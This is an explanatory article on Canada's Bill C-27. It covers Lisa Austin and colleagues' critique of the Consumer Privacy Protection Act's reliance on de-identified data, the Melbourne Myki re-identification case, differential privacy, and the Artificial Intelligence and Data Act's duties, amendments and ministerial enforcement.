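# Lisa Austin on Canada's Bill C-27 and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

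## Bill C-27 and Lisa Austin's part in the debate

Bill C-27 was a 2022 Canadian federal bill that combined a new privacy law for business, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), with the country's first proposed statute on artificial intelligence, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). Lisa Austin, a law professor at the University of Toronto, was one of the bill's early critics, but her criticism concerns the CPPA. In 2022 she and three computer scientists, Aleksandar Nikolov, Nicolas Papernot and David Lie, wrote a commentary on the CPPA for the Schwartz Reisman Institute, *We need a 21st century framework for 21st century problems*. It addresses what organisations may do with data about people after removing the identifying details. It mentions machine learning only as one use of such data and does not discuss AIDA.

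### Three Acts in one bill

The government introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 16 June 2022 as the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022. Most of it had been proposed before. Maggie Arai, a policy researcher at the Schwartz Reisman Institute, explained in *Five things to know about Bill C-27* that the government had put forward earlier versions of the CPPA and of a tribunal Act in Bill C-11 in 2020, and that C-11 died when the Governor General dissolved Parliament for the 2021 election. AIDA had no counterpart in C-11.

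The existing law is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which was about twenty years old when C-27 appeared. It governs how businesses collect, use and disclose personal information, and by default requires them to have the individual's knowledge and consent. According to the statement on constitutional rights that the justice minister tabled in November 2022 (Department of Justice Canada, *Bill C-27*, 2022), the CPPA would have replaced PIPEDA's privacy provisions, and the rest, on electronic alternatives to paper records, would have become the Electronic Documents Act. These changes never took effect, and PIPEDA still applies. When the Privacy Commissioner published a children's privacy code in October 2026, the Canadian Privacy Law Blog (2026) described it as guidance on PIPEDA.

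The CPPA would have kept much of PIPEDA's content and strengthened its enforcement. The Privacy Commissioner, the federal official who oversees the private-sector law, would have gained the power to order a company to stop collecting data. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Bill C-27 summary* lists fines for the most serious offences of up to 5% of global revenue or $25 million, whichever is greater. Individuals would have been able to move their information between organisations or have an organisation dispose of it. One provision would also have covered AI by requiring an organisation to explain, on request, how an automated system made a decision that could significantly affect the person asking.

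A second Act would have created the Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal to hear appeals from the Commissioner's findings and orders and to rule on the penalties the Commissioner recommended. At least three of its members would have needed experience in information and privacy law. Arai pointed out that the Tribunal would have had less leeway to overturn the Commissioner than the Federal Court has in PIPEDA cases.

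AIDA, the third act proposed in the bill, would have required the people responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to identify and reduce risks of harm and biased output. It would also have created criminal offences, including using unlawfully obtained personal information to develop AI. The original text left the criteria for high-impact systems to regulations.

An Act is a law that Parliament passes after debating and voting on its wording. Regulations are binding rules that the cabinet or a minister makes later, under powers the Act confers and without a new vote. Governments use them for technical detail and for matters likely to change. AIDA relied on them heavily, and as Arai observed, none of the regulations it referred to existed yet. Early criticism could therefore be more precise about the CPPA than about AIDA. A critic in 2022 could examine the CPPA's definition of de-identified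 data word by word in the bill, but the scope of AIDA's main duties had not yet been written. Austin probably chose her subject more because of her field than because of this difference.

Some members of Parliament questioned putting three acts in one bill. In the debate of 28 November 2022, reproduced in openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*, Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party asked whether three separate bills would have made more sense, and the Conservative James Bezan agreed that the House should split the bill. The House sent it to committee without splitting it in April 2023, and it was still there when the session ended in January 2025.

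### A privacy lawyer among computer scientists

Austin holds the Chair in Law and Technology at the University of Toronto. The Faculty of Law's page *Lisa Austin* lists her research interests as data governance, privacy law, property law and legal theory, and notes that Canadian courts, including the Supreme Court, have cited her work on privacy. In 2022 she was an associate director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, a University of Toronto centre that studies the social effects of technologies such as AI. She no longer holds that post. By May 2024 an institute event page listed her as on leave from it, and the institute's page *Our Community* now lists her as a faculty affiliate. Lie, her co-author, has since become the institute's director.

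Austin does much of her work with engineers. She co-founded the IT3 Lab, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Lisa Austin* describes as a three-year project in law and engineering to make digital technologies more transparent and accountable. With Lie she has written on data trusts, on safe ways of sharing data, and on training machine-learning models to read privacy policies, so that regulators and consumers could see where data go without reading the policies themselves. Her older work includes more philosophical writing, such as the 2014 chapter "Enough About Me: Why Privacy is About Power, Not Consent (or Harm)". She returns to that doubt about consent in her first post on Bill C-11.

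### What she had asked for before the bill

In August 2020 the government of Ontario opened a consultation on privacy in the private sector. Austin responded in a letter with Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and strategic management who was then director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute. Jovana Jankovic reported on the letter in *Improving private sector privacy for Ontarians*, which the institute published on 17 November 2020, the day Bill C-11 had its first reading in Ottawa.

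Austin and Hadfield thought privacy law wrongly treated data as passing between one individual and one organisation. In practice, third parties collect and circulate much of it, consumers do not understand what happens to it, and the category of "personal information" no longer fits the way organisations process data. They thought newer methods such as de-identification repeated the mistake, because these focus on features of the data and ignore both the analysis run on it and the computing environment used. Their alternative drew on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the result of an analysis can change when one person's data is added or removed. They also cautioned against Ontario's idea of simply dropping consent in some cases. They wrote that when an organisation does not rely on consent, it should have to collect, use and disclose data reasonably and be open about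 how it does so.

Over the following winter, the Schwartz Reisman Institute ran a series of posts on Bill C-11, alongside a discussion group that Austin was launching with computer scientists and policy experts, according to the institute's *Privacy law reform around the world*. She wrote the opening post alone. In *Who decides?*, Austin welcomed the idea of new exceptions to consent because she thought consent did less for privacy than people suppose. Privacy policies rarely inform anyone, and a firm can make agreement a condition of the service. She gave the example of a shopper who wants a parcel delivered and so has to give an address. The shop may require "consent" to collect the address, but that consent adds nothing to the decision to order. The shopper's protection comes from the rule that the shop may demand only the data it needs, with regulators and courts to decide what "need"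 means.

Austin objected to how C-11 was drafted. The bill would have let an organisation proceed without consent where obtaining it was impracticable because the organisation had no direct relationship with the person. Austin wanted that clause removed, since data brokers and analytics companies typically have no direct relationship with the people whose data they hold. She also found a gap in the penalties. The rule that limited data to what was necessary carried penalties, but it applied only to collection. For use and disclosure, the availability of a less intrusive method at about the same cost was one factor to consider, and a firm that ignored it risked none of the new penalties.

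The next post, *Bill C-11 and exceptions to consent for de-identified personal information*, is more favourable in tone than the later commentary. Austin and Lie approved of keeping de-identified data within the law under lighter duties, because research has found no sharp line between data that identify people and data that do not, but they doubted that C-11 did this consistently. Privacy commissioners had recently investigated Cadillac Fairview, which tracked shoppers through identifiers on their mobile devices, and had concluded that the identifiers were not personal information in the circumstances. On that reasoning, C-11 might not apply at all to a company that gathered hard-to-identify data from the start, but would still apply to one that gathered personal information and then de-identified it to the same level of risk.

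Austin and Lie also expected the new rules to favour the largest technology companies. C-11 would have let an organisation use its own de-identified data for internal research without consent, which would most help organisations that already hold a lot of data. Smaller organisations would need others to disclose data to them, which C-11 allowed for only a few kinds of recipient and purpose. Austin and Lie suggested expanding the exception for socially beneficial purposes, and asked that the test of an "appropriate" purpose cover harms beyond individual privacy, such as profiling.

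By mid-February 2021, the four people who later wrote the C-27 commentary had proposed a replacement in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Why we should regulate information about persons, not "personal information"*. They wanted the law to cover all information relating to individuals or groups, whether or not it identifies anyone, and to require everyone who processes it to take reasonable steps to reduce privacy risk. This included the risk of identifying a person and the risk of inferring something about a specific person who remains unidentified. They compared the proposal to speed limits, which restrict speeding because it is risky, even though a speeding driver may wrong no one in particular. Whether an organisation also needs consent would be a separate question, on which they took no position. They also wanted AI developers to have duties of data quality, because developers can build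 a machine-learning model from inaccurate or biased data that are not personal information, and an insurer may then use the model to set premiums.

Austin applied the same idea of privacy risk in a consultation on the public sector. The Privacy Act, which is separate from PIPEDA, governs federal institutions, including police and security agencies. The Department of Justice had suggested letting these bodies collect whatever personal information was "reasonably required" for their work. In *Public consultation on the Privacy Act* (2021), Austin and Andrea Slane, a professor of legal studies at Ontario Tech University, argued that this standard was too weak. Under the proposal, agencies would have to consider less intrusive means only if the costs and benefits were comparable, which in effect let them collect more than they needed whenever that was cheaper. They asked for a test of what is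 "necessary and proportional" and a general duty to reduce privacy risk that would also cover de-identified information.

The department worried that a necessity test would make it harder for agencies to adopt AI, which needs large amounts of data whose relevance nobody can specify in advance. Austin and Slane replied that C-11 already held private companies to a necessity test, and that public trust would suffer if the state, which can collect data without consent, gave itself a looser rule. They added that problems with AI often come from the reuse of data rather than its initial collection.

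Two of their eight recommendations directly concern AI. They opposed any exemption for law enforcement or national security from transparency about automated decisions, and in their section on accuracy they called for annual reports on error and bias in the AI tools that government bodies use. Austin signed these recommendations, but they concern the state's own use of AI and date from more than a year before AIDA existed, so they are poor evidence of what she thought of an Act about commerce in AI systems.

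### The 2022 commentary and the pieces around it

After C-27 appeared, the institute began another series, whose second piece was a commentary by Austin, Nikolov, Papernot and Lie. They objected that the CPPA still relied on de-identification, which they considered obsolete, but they did not reject the bill as a whole. Austin, Lie and colleagues (2022) made the same criticism more mildly that year in *Request for Information (RFI) on Advancing Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, written for a US government consultation on privacy technology. They agreed with the Canadian plan to regulate de-identified but not anonymous information and to exempt de-identified information from some duties, including consent. But they were disappointed by the continued focus on de-identification and the lack of a broad duty to minimise privacy risk. This is arguably a softer line than in 2021, when they wanted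 the law to cover anonymous information as well, at least as a starting point.

Other authors wrote the rest of the series, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute did not present the pieces as a joint position. Arai's overview, which came first, covers AIDA and is warmer in tone. She called the bill "an exciting step forward for Canada", while Austin and her co-authors called the CPPA disappointing. The institute introduced the remaining three pieces, like Austin's, as responses to the CPPA. In *How will Bill C-27 impact youth privacy?*, Michael Beauvais and Leslie Regan Shade found the draft's requirements on consent and choice insufficient for young people. Matthew Marinett asked how far the new law would restrict targeted advertising and recommendations on large platforms, and thought the answer depended on how one reads the platforms' "necessary and legitimate interests".

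Jamie Duncan and Wendy Wong's concerns come closest to Austin's. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Data rights will not save democracy*, they objected that C-27 dealt with harm to individuals, although data collection affects whole communities. Austin and Lie had raised a related concern about profiling in their writing on C-11. However, Austin did not co-write the later piece, and the argument against relying on individual data rights is Duncan and Wong's.

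## The published commentary: why de-identified data is the wrong standard

The CPPA would have given organisations two ways to analyse personal information without consent. Section 21 let an organisation use the information for its own research, analysis and development. Section 39 let it disclose the information for a "socially beneficial purpose", which Bill C-27 defines as one related to health, public amenities or infrastructure, the environment, or anything else that regulations add. The recipients could be government institutions, health care institutions, universities, public libraries, or organisations with a public mandate for such work. In both cases the organisation had to de-identify the information first.

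In their Schwartz Reisman Institute commentary, Austin, Nikolov, Papernot and Lie addressed the requirement to de-identify data rather than the missing consent. They concluded that the CPPA would not encourage organisations to adopt the best available methods of private data analysis, because it relied on what privacy researchers consider "a failed paradigm".

### The Victorian transit data

The commentary opens with a case from Australia. In 2018 the government of Victoria gave a data science competition three years of records from Myki, the smart card that passengers tap on Melbourne's public transport. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2019), in *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off*, counted 15,184,336 cards and nearly two billion taps in the files, which anyone could download. The files held no names, and an identifier replaced each card's real number. But the same identifier appeared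 on every trip made with the card, along with the place and the time to the second.

The three researchers, computer scientists at the University of Melbourne, first looked for themselves in the data. Two of them had registered their cards and could look up their recent trips online. The time of one of Rubinstein's taps matched 48 cards, and adding a second tap left only his. A second tap also narrowed Culnane's search from 59 cards to one. They then looked for cards that had touched on at the same stop within five seconds of their own. Culnane's and Rubinstein's cards appeared in each other's results, on dates when the two had attended the same meetings.

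A single shared trip could be enough to identify someone's card. Culnane had once boarded a tram with an acquaintance, Peter Tonoli, after an evening seminar. Four cards in the data matched that boarding. Two were concession cards and one had hardly been used, so the fourth had to be Tonoli's, and it revealed the rest of his recorded trips. The researchers also identified a stranger, Anthony Carbines, a member of the state parliament, by matching 18 of his tweets about train travel to one card. Three of the tweets would have been enough even if he had carried an ordinary card instead of a parliamentarian's pass.

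Removing names did not protect travellers because their pattern of trips identified them. In a sample week, the place and exact time of one random tap singled out close to 80% of cards. Less precise times made cards harder to single out, but only gradually. Three taps and their locations still singled out more than half the cards when times were cut to the hour, and almost 30% when only the date was left. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2019) recounted in *Two data points enough to spot you in open transport records* that the researchers made their first identifications within about three months of the release. Investigators later found that Public Transport Victoria had breached the state's privacy law, according to CSIRO, the Australian science agency whose data specialists advised on the case.

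Austin and her co-authors argued from such cases that whether a detail identifies someone depends on what the observer already knows or will learn later. An organisation preparing a dataset cannot know this, so it cannot list in advance the identifiers it needs to remove. Papernot later told a parliamentary committee, in testimony reproduced by openparliament.ca, that each new data leak makes earlier de-identified data easier to match to people. A hospital that removes details from its records before training a machine-learning model may also lose the signals that would have made the model useful to patients.

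The Myki case supports only part of this argument. Culnane and his colleagues found that, apart from the card numbers, the government had done little or nothing to de-identify the data. The case therefore shows that removing names is inadequate, but not that a careful effort would fail. It is still a fair test of the CPPA, whose definition required little more than removing names.

### What the CPPA required

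Section 2(1) defined de-identifying information as modifying it so that a person "cannot be directly identified from it", although some risk of identification remained. The definition did not cover indirect identification, where someone identifies a person by combining the data with other information. The Myki files would probably have met this definition. The French version, which has equal legal force, was even weaker because it required only that the risk of direct identification be reduced.

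Bill C-11 had set a higher standard. As Austin and Lie noted at the time, its definition of "de-identify" covered identification in reasonably foreseeable circumstances, "alone or in combination with other information". C-27 moved indirect identification into a separate definition of "anonymize", which required that nobody could identify a person by any means. Anonymised information fell outside the CPPA. A great deal of data met C-27's standard for de-identification but not for anonymisation, because it named nobody but a determined person could still identify the people in it.

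One of the CPPA's two main safeguards for such data was section 75, which prohibited re-identification. The authors objected that it bound only "organizations" and so did not cover rogue employees or members of the public who obtained data after a breach. This is somewhat overstated, because the bill defined an organisation to include a person, so section 75 might well have covered someone who re-identified records to sell them. But the CPPA applied mainly to commercial activity and exempted individuals acting for purely personal purposes. It would therefore not have covered a former partner or curious co-worker, who were among the people the Myki researchers worried about most.

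Under section 75, knowingly re-identifying someone was an offence that carried a fine, but the new administrative penalties did not apply, so an organisation that re-identified someone through negligence faced no serious penalty. Austin and Lie had criticised the same gap in C-11. They had also pointed out that C-11 allowed "socially beneficial" disclosures to bodies outside the Act, which the ban on re-identification would not bind. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had suggested contracts to limit what such recipients could do with the data.

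The other safeguard, section 74, required the technical and administrative measures applied to the information to be proportionate to its sensitivity and to the purpose of de-identifying it. The authors argued that proportionality depends on the goal, which here was de-identification as the CPPA defined it. So although section 74 looks like a duty to match protection to risk, an organisation that had made direct identification impossible could claim to have met it, however easy indirect identification remained. A court might have disagreed, because the definition itself referred to a remaining risk, and a duty to take administrative measures would have little point if it ignored that risk. But organisations would not have known until a court ruled.

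The authors doubted that the CPPA's general security duties could fill the gap. Access controls and data-sharing agreements do not stop an authorised user from inferring more than intended, and someone who steals the data can ignore the agreements. It was also unclear whether a regulator would read the general duties as requiring more than the specific rules on de-identification.

### Differential privacy and the wording of the Act

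The authors prefer methods that protect the analysis rather than the dataset. They mention homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, and federated learning, which trains a model without first pooling everyone's data. Their legal argument rests mostly on differential privacy.

In *To guarantee privacy, focus on the algorithms, not the data*, Papernot and Nikolov (2021) explained why even statistics need protection. Suppose someone asks how many computer science professors at the University of Toronto smoke, and then how many of those born outside Bulgaria smoke. Each total covers many people, but subtracting one from the other reveals whether one of the two authors, the only professor in the group born in Bulgaria, smokes. Machine-learning models can also leak information, because they usually perform better on the examples they were trained on. A correct prediction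 about a person is therefore some evidence that their record was in the training data. If the model was trained on a hospital's patients, the presence of that record may be enough to reveal that the person was ill.

Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding randomness to the analysis. An algorithm M is differentially private with privacy loss parameter ε (epsilon) if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set S of possible results,

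Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here Pr means probability and e is about 2.718. If ε is 0, one person's data make no difference to the result, so no one can learn anything about any individual from it. As ε grows, the result can depend more on a single person's data.

The formula limits what an observer can learn. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that your record is in the data or not, so the odds are 1 to 1. Seeing the result can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. With ε = 1, they rise to at most 2.718 to 1, a confidence of 2.718/3.718, or about 73%. If the organisation releases a second result from the same data, also with ε = 1 and with fresh randomness, the two values of ε add up to 2. The odds can then reach e² to 1, or about 7.39 to 1, and the observer's confidence can reach about 88%. After a third such release, it could reach 95%.

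The authors prefer this method mainly because the same limit on the odds holds whatever else the observer knows. But the protection depends heavily on the value chosen for ε. With ε = 10, the observer's confidence could rise from 50% to more than 99.99%, and the algorithm would still count as differentially private. The commentary presents ε as a parameter to tune and does not suggest what value the law should use.

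In the smoking example, Papernot and Nikolov proposed flipping some coins for each question and adding the number of tails to the true total. Subtracting the two totals then yields mostly noise. (Strictly, coin flips satisfy a slightly looser version of the formula, because the number of tails has a maximum and an extreme result can occasionally give someone away.)

The CPPA's wording does not fit differential privacy. Section 21 applied only if the organisation de-identified the information before using it, and de-identifying meant modifying the information. A differentially private algorithm can run on the original records and add noise only to the answer. A company that locked the records away and showed its research staff only noisy totals might therefore not have qualified for the exception, even though it protected people far better than a company that qualified by deleting names and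 giving staff the file. C-11's definition had also covered creating new information from personal information, which could describe a noisy total, but C-27 dropped those words. This mismatch seems to be the strongest point in the commentary, since it holds even if de-identification works better than the authors believe.

They also suggested that a law written around differential privacy might not need a ban on re-identification, because nothing anyone does to a differentially private result can weaken its guarantee. That is true of the results, but the organisation would still hold the original records, and the law would need some rule against employees looking people up in them.

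### The proposed replacement

The authors wanted to replace de-identified information with "functionally non-identifying information". This is information about people that an organisation manages with protective techniques, so that its processing and the other available information do not make identifying someone reasonably foreseeable or significantly more likely. The techniques, which organisations could combine, include modifying the data, creating new information from them, using privacy-protective analysis, and controlling access through a trusted computing environment.

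An earlier version appeared in the 2021 Schwartz Reisman Institute post on regulating "information about persons". The authors explained there that "functionally" signals that identifiability depends on the context of processing as well as on the data. In the 2021 version, the safeguards were meant to "ensure" that identification was not foreseeable, while the 2022 version refers to mitigating risks, which is an easier standard to meet.

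The new category would clearly accommodate differential privacy. But it has the same problem the authors found in de-identification, because someone must still judge what is "reasonably foreseeable" given everything else that is known or available. They therefore propose a separate duty that does not depend on identifiability. Any organisation handling information that has not been anonymised would have to keep "privacy risks" proportionate to its purpose and to the sensitivity of the information. In 2021 they had argued that a law acts too late if it applies only once identification is foreseeable, because several databases that do not identify a person on their own may together reveal a lot about that person.

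This duty depends on the meaning of "privacy risk", which the commentary defines in two ways. Its separate definition covers only the risk of learning something about a specific individual "that could not be learned without their data". The proportionality clause defines the term more broadly, as "a risk of learning information about a specific individual".

Suppose a differentially private study links a genetic variant to a disease, and an insurer that knows a certain man carries the variant now expects him to fall ill. The insurer would have learned this even if he had never taken part in the study, so the study poses no privacy risk to him of the kind the separate definition describes. It does pose a privacy risk to him under the proportionality clause, and differential privacy does nothing to reduce that risk. Almost any useful finding about people would create a privacy risk under that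 clause. The separate definition also leaves room for other risks, because the term only "includes" the risk it describes.

This may be a drafting slip, but each version serves a purpose the authors care about. The limited version matches differential privacy, which they said they wanted the law to align with. The broad version is closer to their 2021 definition, which covered any increase in the risk of inferring information about a specific individual. It also better fits Austin and Lie's earlier concern about profiling, where conclusions about one person often come from other people's data. Parliament could not have adopted both versions as they stand, and the limited one would have required another rule for profiling.

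### Replies to the argument

The commentary barely discusses how much of the CPPA would still have applied to de-identified data. Under section 2(3), such data would have counted as personal information except under certain listed provisions. These included the research and social-benefit exceptions and people's rights to see, correct, move or dispose of their information. Some of these exemptions make sense, since an organisation would have to re-identify a record to show it to the right person. The ordinary rules would have applied to everything else, including security and, for most other uses, consent.

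One of those rules, section 12, partly answers the authors' objection to section 74. It allowed an organisation to handle personal information only in ways a reasonable person would consider appropriate, even where it did not need consent. One factor was whether the loss of privacy was proportionate to the benefits, given the organisation's protective measures, "technical or otherwise". This test did not depend on the definition of de-identification, so a regulator could have used it against a company that disclosed something like the Myki data. But the provisions for enforcing it were weak. In 2023, Daniel Therrien, the Privacy Commissioner until 2022, was still asking for penalties to cover every breach of section 12.

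Therrien spoke at a hearing on 24 October 2023, recorded in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2023). At the same hearing, Khaled El Emam, who holds a research chair in medical AI at the University of Ottawa, and the privacy lawyer Adam Kardash defended de-identification and anonymisation. They represented the Canadian Anonymization Network, whose members are large data holders. El Emam described both practices as risk management, in which an organisation modifies the data and adds security, privacy and contractual controls until the risk of re-identification is very small. No method brings the risk to zero, so he and Kardash thought the CPPA's definition of "anonymize" was impossible to meet in practice. They wanted the definition to refer to the "reasonably foreseeable risk in the circumstances".

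A committee member asked Kardash about the data on people's movements that the phone company Telus supplied to the Public Health Agency of Canada during the pandemic. Kardash replied that the Privacy Commissioner's office had concluded that the agency received nothing identifiable, because of the combination of technical methods and controls. He had acted in that investigation, so his account is not neutral, but the case seems to have gone better than Myki, and it suggests that "failed paradigm" is too sweeping if de-identification includes such controls.

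The two sides are closer on this point than their language suggests. The authors' definition also allows modified data and controlled access, and uses the same idea of reasonable foreseeability. They disagree more about the consequences. The network wanted the CPPA to exclude data that passed the test, whereas the authors would have kept functionally non-identifying information under the law. El Emam's estimate of a very small risk also depends on assumptions about what an attacker knows, and differential privacy avoids those assumptions.

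Neither witness gave much reason to think the CPPA's rules for de-identified data were sufficient. Kardash told the committee that such data remained subject to all the statute's protections, but section 2(3) contradicts this. He described de-identification under the CPPA as only removing direct identifiers. His network asked for more safeguards on socially beneficial disclosures, which would require organisations to notify the Privacy Commissioner and sign an agreement binding the recipient.

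Differential privacy makes data less accurate. New South Wales published data from its Opal transit card that had much in common with Myki's, but the state released only the number of taps at each place in each quarter of an hour, with noise added. The release covered two separate weeks (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2017, *Privacy Assessment of De-identified Opal Data*). Nobody can use these data to follow a passenger from one trip to the next, including transport planners, who may need to know where people change trains or how they travel across the day. In their later study of Myki, Culnane and colleagues accepted this loss of detail as generally inevitable and still recommended the Opal approach for public releases.

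The loss is much greater for small groups. A standard method adds noise averaging 1/ε to a count, which is about one person when ε = 1 and ten when ε = 0.1. An error of ten hardly matters in a count of 10,000 passengers, but it makes a count of twelve patients with a rare disease useless. Papernot and Nikolov acknowledged the trade-off and noted that the US Census Bureau and several large technology companies had adopted the method anyway. The 2022 commentary points out that de-identification also reduces accuracy, but does not compare the two methods on the same task. For rare diseases, closely supervised access to detailed records may be better, and the commentary's definition of functionally non-identifying information would permit it.

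## The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act: its text and its critics

AIDA had 41 sections and covered AI in business. The Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* explains that the act applied only to international and interprovincial trade, so it might not have covered a system built and used within a single province. It also excluded federal government institutions and any product or service controlled by the Minister of National Defence or the heads of two intelligence agencies.

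### The duties in the original text

Most of the Act's duties fell on whoever was "responsible" for an AI system. Under section 5, that meant anyone who, in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce, designed or developed a system, made it available for use, or managed its operation. One system could therefore have several responsible persons, including companies and partnerships.

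Each of them had to assess whether the system was high-impact. If it was, they had to set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output, and monitor whether those measures worked. They also had to keep records and tell the minister if the system caused, or was likely to cause, "material harm". Anyone who supplied or ran the system had to publish a plain-language description of it online. Separately, section 6 required any business that used anonymised data for AI to set up measures for anonymising and managing the data, whether or not the system was high-impact.

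AIDA defined harm as physical or psychological injury to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual. Output was biased if it treated someone worse, directly or indirectly and without justification, on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race, sex or disability. Output was not considered biased if it was intended to reduce a group's disadvantage and did reduce it.

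If the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that a firm had broken these rules, the minister could order the firm to audit itself or hire an independent auditor, in either case at its own expense. The minister could then order the firm to address whatever the audit found. The minister could also order a firm to stop using or supplying a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm.

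A company that breached its duties could be fined up to $10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater, unless it showed it had exercised due diligence. These figures appear in the full text in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*, compiled by the lawyers Richard Austin (not Lisa Austin), Akinremi and Di Felice (2023). Three criminal offences carried fines of up to $25 million or 5% of revenue, and individuals could go to prison for up to five years less a day. The offences were knowingly using unlawfully obtained personal information for AI; supplying a system that caused serious harm, knowing that this was likely or being reckless about it; and supplying a system to defraud the public and cause someone substantial economic loss.

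### A firm that screens job applicants

Suppose a Toronto firm sells employers across Canada software that ranks job applicants. From the bill's original text, the firm's lawyers could have worked out that it was responsible for the system, because it designed the software and sold it across provincial borders. They could also have worked out that the output was biased if the software marked women down without justification, that knowingly training it on résumés from a data breach was a crime, and how large the fines could be. But they could not have told whether the main duties applied to the firm, because sections 36 and 37 left that question, and most of the practical ones, to regulations.

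| What the firm needed to know | Who would have decided |
|---|---|
| Whether its software was high-impact | Cabinet, s. 36(b) |
| How to carry out that assessment | Cabinet, s. 36(d) |
| Which mitigation and monitoring measures were enough | Cabinet, s. 36(c) |
| When worse treatment was justified, and so not biased output | Cabinet, s. 36(a) |
| When harm was "material" | Cabinet, s. 36(e) |
| How to notify the minister of such harm | Minister, s. 37(c) |
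| Which records to keep | Minister, s. 37(a) |
| When and how to publish its description, and what to add to it | Minister, s. 37(b) |
| Who was qualified to audit it | Cabinet, s. 36(f) |
| Which breaches carried administrative penalties, and how large they were | Cabinet, s. 29(4) |

This firm's software might favour applicants with unbroken work histories, which disadvantages women who have taken maternity leave. Whether that is bias depends on whether there is a "justification" for the preference. The government discussed a similar problem in its companion document to AIDA, which it published on 13 March 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Companion Document for the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)*. Income is relevant to credit decisions, but it also correlates with race and sex. The government suggested that using income could be justified, but not if the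 system amplified the correlation or produced unfair results for particular people.

The companion document, reproduced in AGORA's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, also listed employment screening systems among those that interested the government. By the spring of 2023, the firm could therefore guess that AIDA would cover it, although the document did not bind the cabinet.

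The same document gave an example in which Firm A trains and sells a high-impact system and Firm B operates it. Firm A would have to test the system and document its limitations, while Firm B would have to use it within those limits, monitor it and publish a description of it. But sections 8 and 9 of the Act placed the same duties of mitigation and monitoring on everyone responsible for a system, so this division of duties depended on regulations that nobody had written.

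### The November 2023 amendments

On 28 November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the industry committee the text of the government's amendments to AIDA and a guide to them from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023). In his letter, he acknowledged that stakeholders and parliamentarians had most consistently asked for more clarity.

The amendments defined high-impact systems by a schedule of seven classes of use:

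1. decisions about employment
2. decisions about access to services, and their type, cost or priority
3. biometric identification without consent, or biometric assessment of behaviour or state of mind
4. moderation and ranking of content on online platforms
5. health care and emergency services, except medical devices that another law already covered
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies
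7. law enforcement

The first class expressly included recruitment and hiring, which answered the Toronto firm's main question. The firm's duties were also much clearer. Before first selling the software, it had to assess the effects of its intended and reasonably foreseeable uses, set up measures against harm and bias, and test those measures. It also had to build in features for human oversight, make sure the software performed reliably, and write a manual for employers.

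An employer that ran the software had to have people oversee it, let users give feedback, and publish the description. If the employer had reasonable grounds to suspect serious harm, it had to investigate, and if it found such harm, stop the system and file a report. A vendor that operated the software for its customers might have had both sets of duties. If the software interviewed applicants by chat and they could mistake it for a person, whoever ran it also had to tell them it was an AI system. That rule applied to all AI systems, high-impact or not.

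The assessments, mitigation measures, oversight features and manual all still had to follow regulations that did not exist, and the cabinet could still decide what justified worse treatment. "Serious harm" replaced "material harm" but was also undefined. The department's examples, death and bodily harm, are of little help in recruitment. If the firm was already selling its software, it did not know how much time it would have to comply. The cabinet could also add, change or remove classes by regulation, after considering factors such as the severity of the effects and whether another law already dealt with them adequately.

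The new rules for general-purpose systems (those designed for many different uses) were stricter in one respect, because they required an outside assessor to check compliance before release. Hiring software needed no such check unless regulations added one, even though the government had put employment first on its list.

### The minister and the Commissioner

The original text gave nearly all enforcement powers to a minister, by default the Minister of Industry, whose department also promotes Canadian AI companies. The minister could designate a senior official of the department as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, but did not have to, and the Commissioner would have only the powers the minister delegated. The law firm Blakes contrasted this with the Privacy Commissioner, who is an independent agent of Parliament.

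The government defended the arrangement in its companion document. It argued that because AI regulation was new, enforcement decisions would affect policy, and officials would need to develop policy and enforcement together under the minister's direction in the early years. It also pointed out that the Public Prosecution Service, not the minister, would decide whom to prosecute.

Critics objected that one department would both promote and regulate the AI industry. A minister who wants Canadian AI companies to grow has a reason not to scrutinize them closely. In *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, Brandusescu and Sieber (2025) compared the arrangement to nuclear regulation, which they consider the main example of how agencies with both roles fail. The comparison is a reasonable warning, but it cannot show how the department would have enforced AIDA, which never came into force.

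The amendments gave some of the minister's powers directly to the Commissioner, who could demand a firm's written accountability framework, audit the firm, enter its premises and test its systems. The Commissioner also had to publish an annual report. If the minister requested an audit and there were no reasonable grounds for one, the Commissioner had to refuse and explain why in writing.

The amendments gave the Commissioner a clearer job but not much more independence. The minister still chose the Commissioner from the department's officials, and the text provided no fixed term or protection from removal. The minister also kept the power to order a firm to fix or withdraw a system. If the minister designated nobody, the Commissioner's powers passed to the minister.

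### Flexible rules and their critics

The government wanted to define high-impact systems in regulations so that it could identify them precisely, align with foreign laws such as the EU's AI Act, and update the criteria as the technology changed. The timetable in its companion document was six months to consult on the regulations, twelve to draft them, three to consult on the drafts and three to bring them into force. AIDA would therefore have started at least two years after the bill passed, and no sooner than 2025. In the first years the government meant to concentrate on education and voluntary compliance, and to introduce administrative penalties once the regulatory system had matured.

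This argument had some merit. The original text had no separate rules for general-purpose systems, and within seventeen months the government had decided that they needed some. But it proposed those rules to Parliament as amendments, which suggests that putting rules in the Act need not have prevented it from adapting. In *AIDA companion document overview and questions*, the lawyer Barry Sookman (2023) called the companion document an "information and marketing document" that did not answer the fundamental criticisms.

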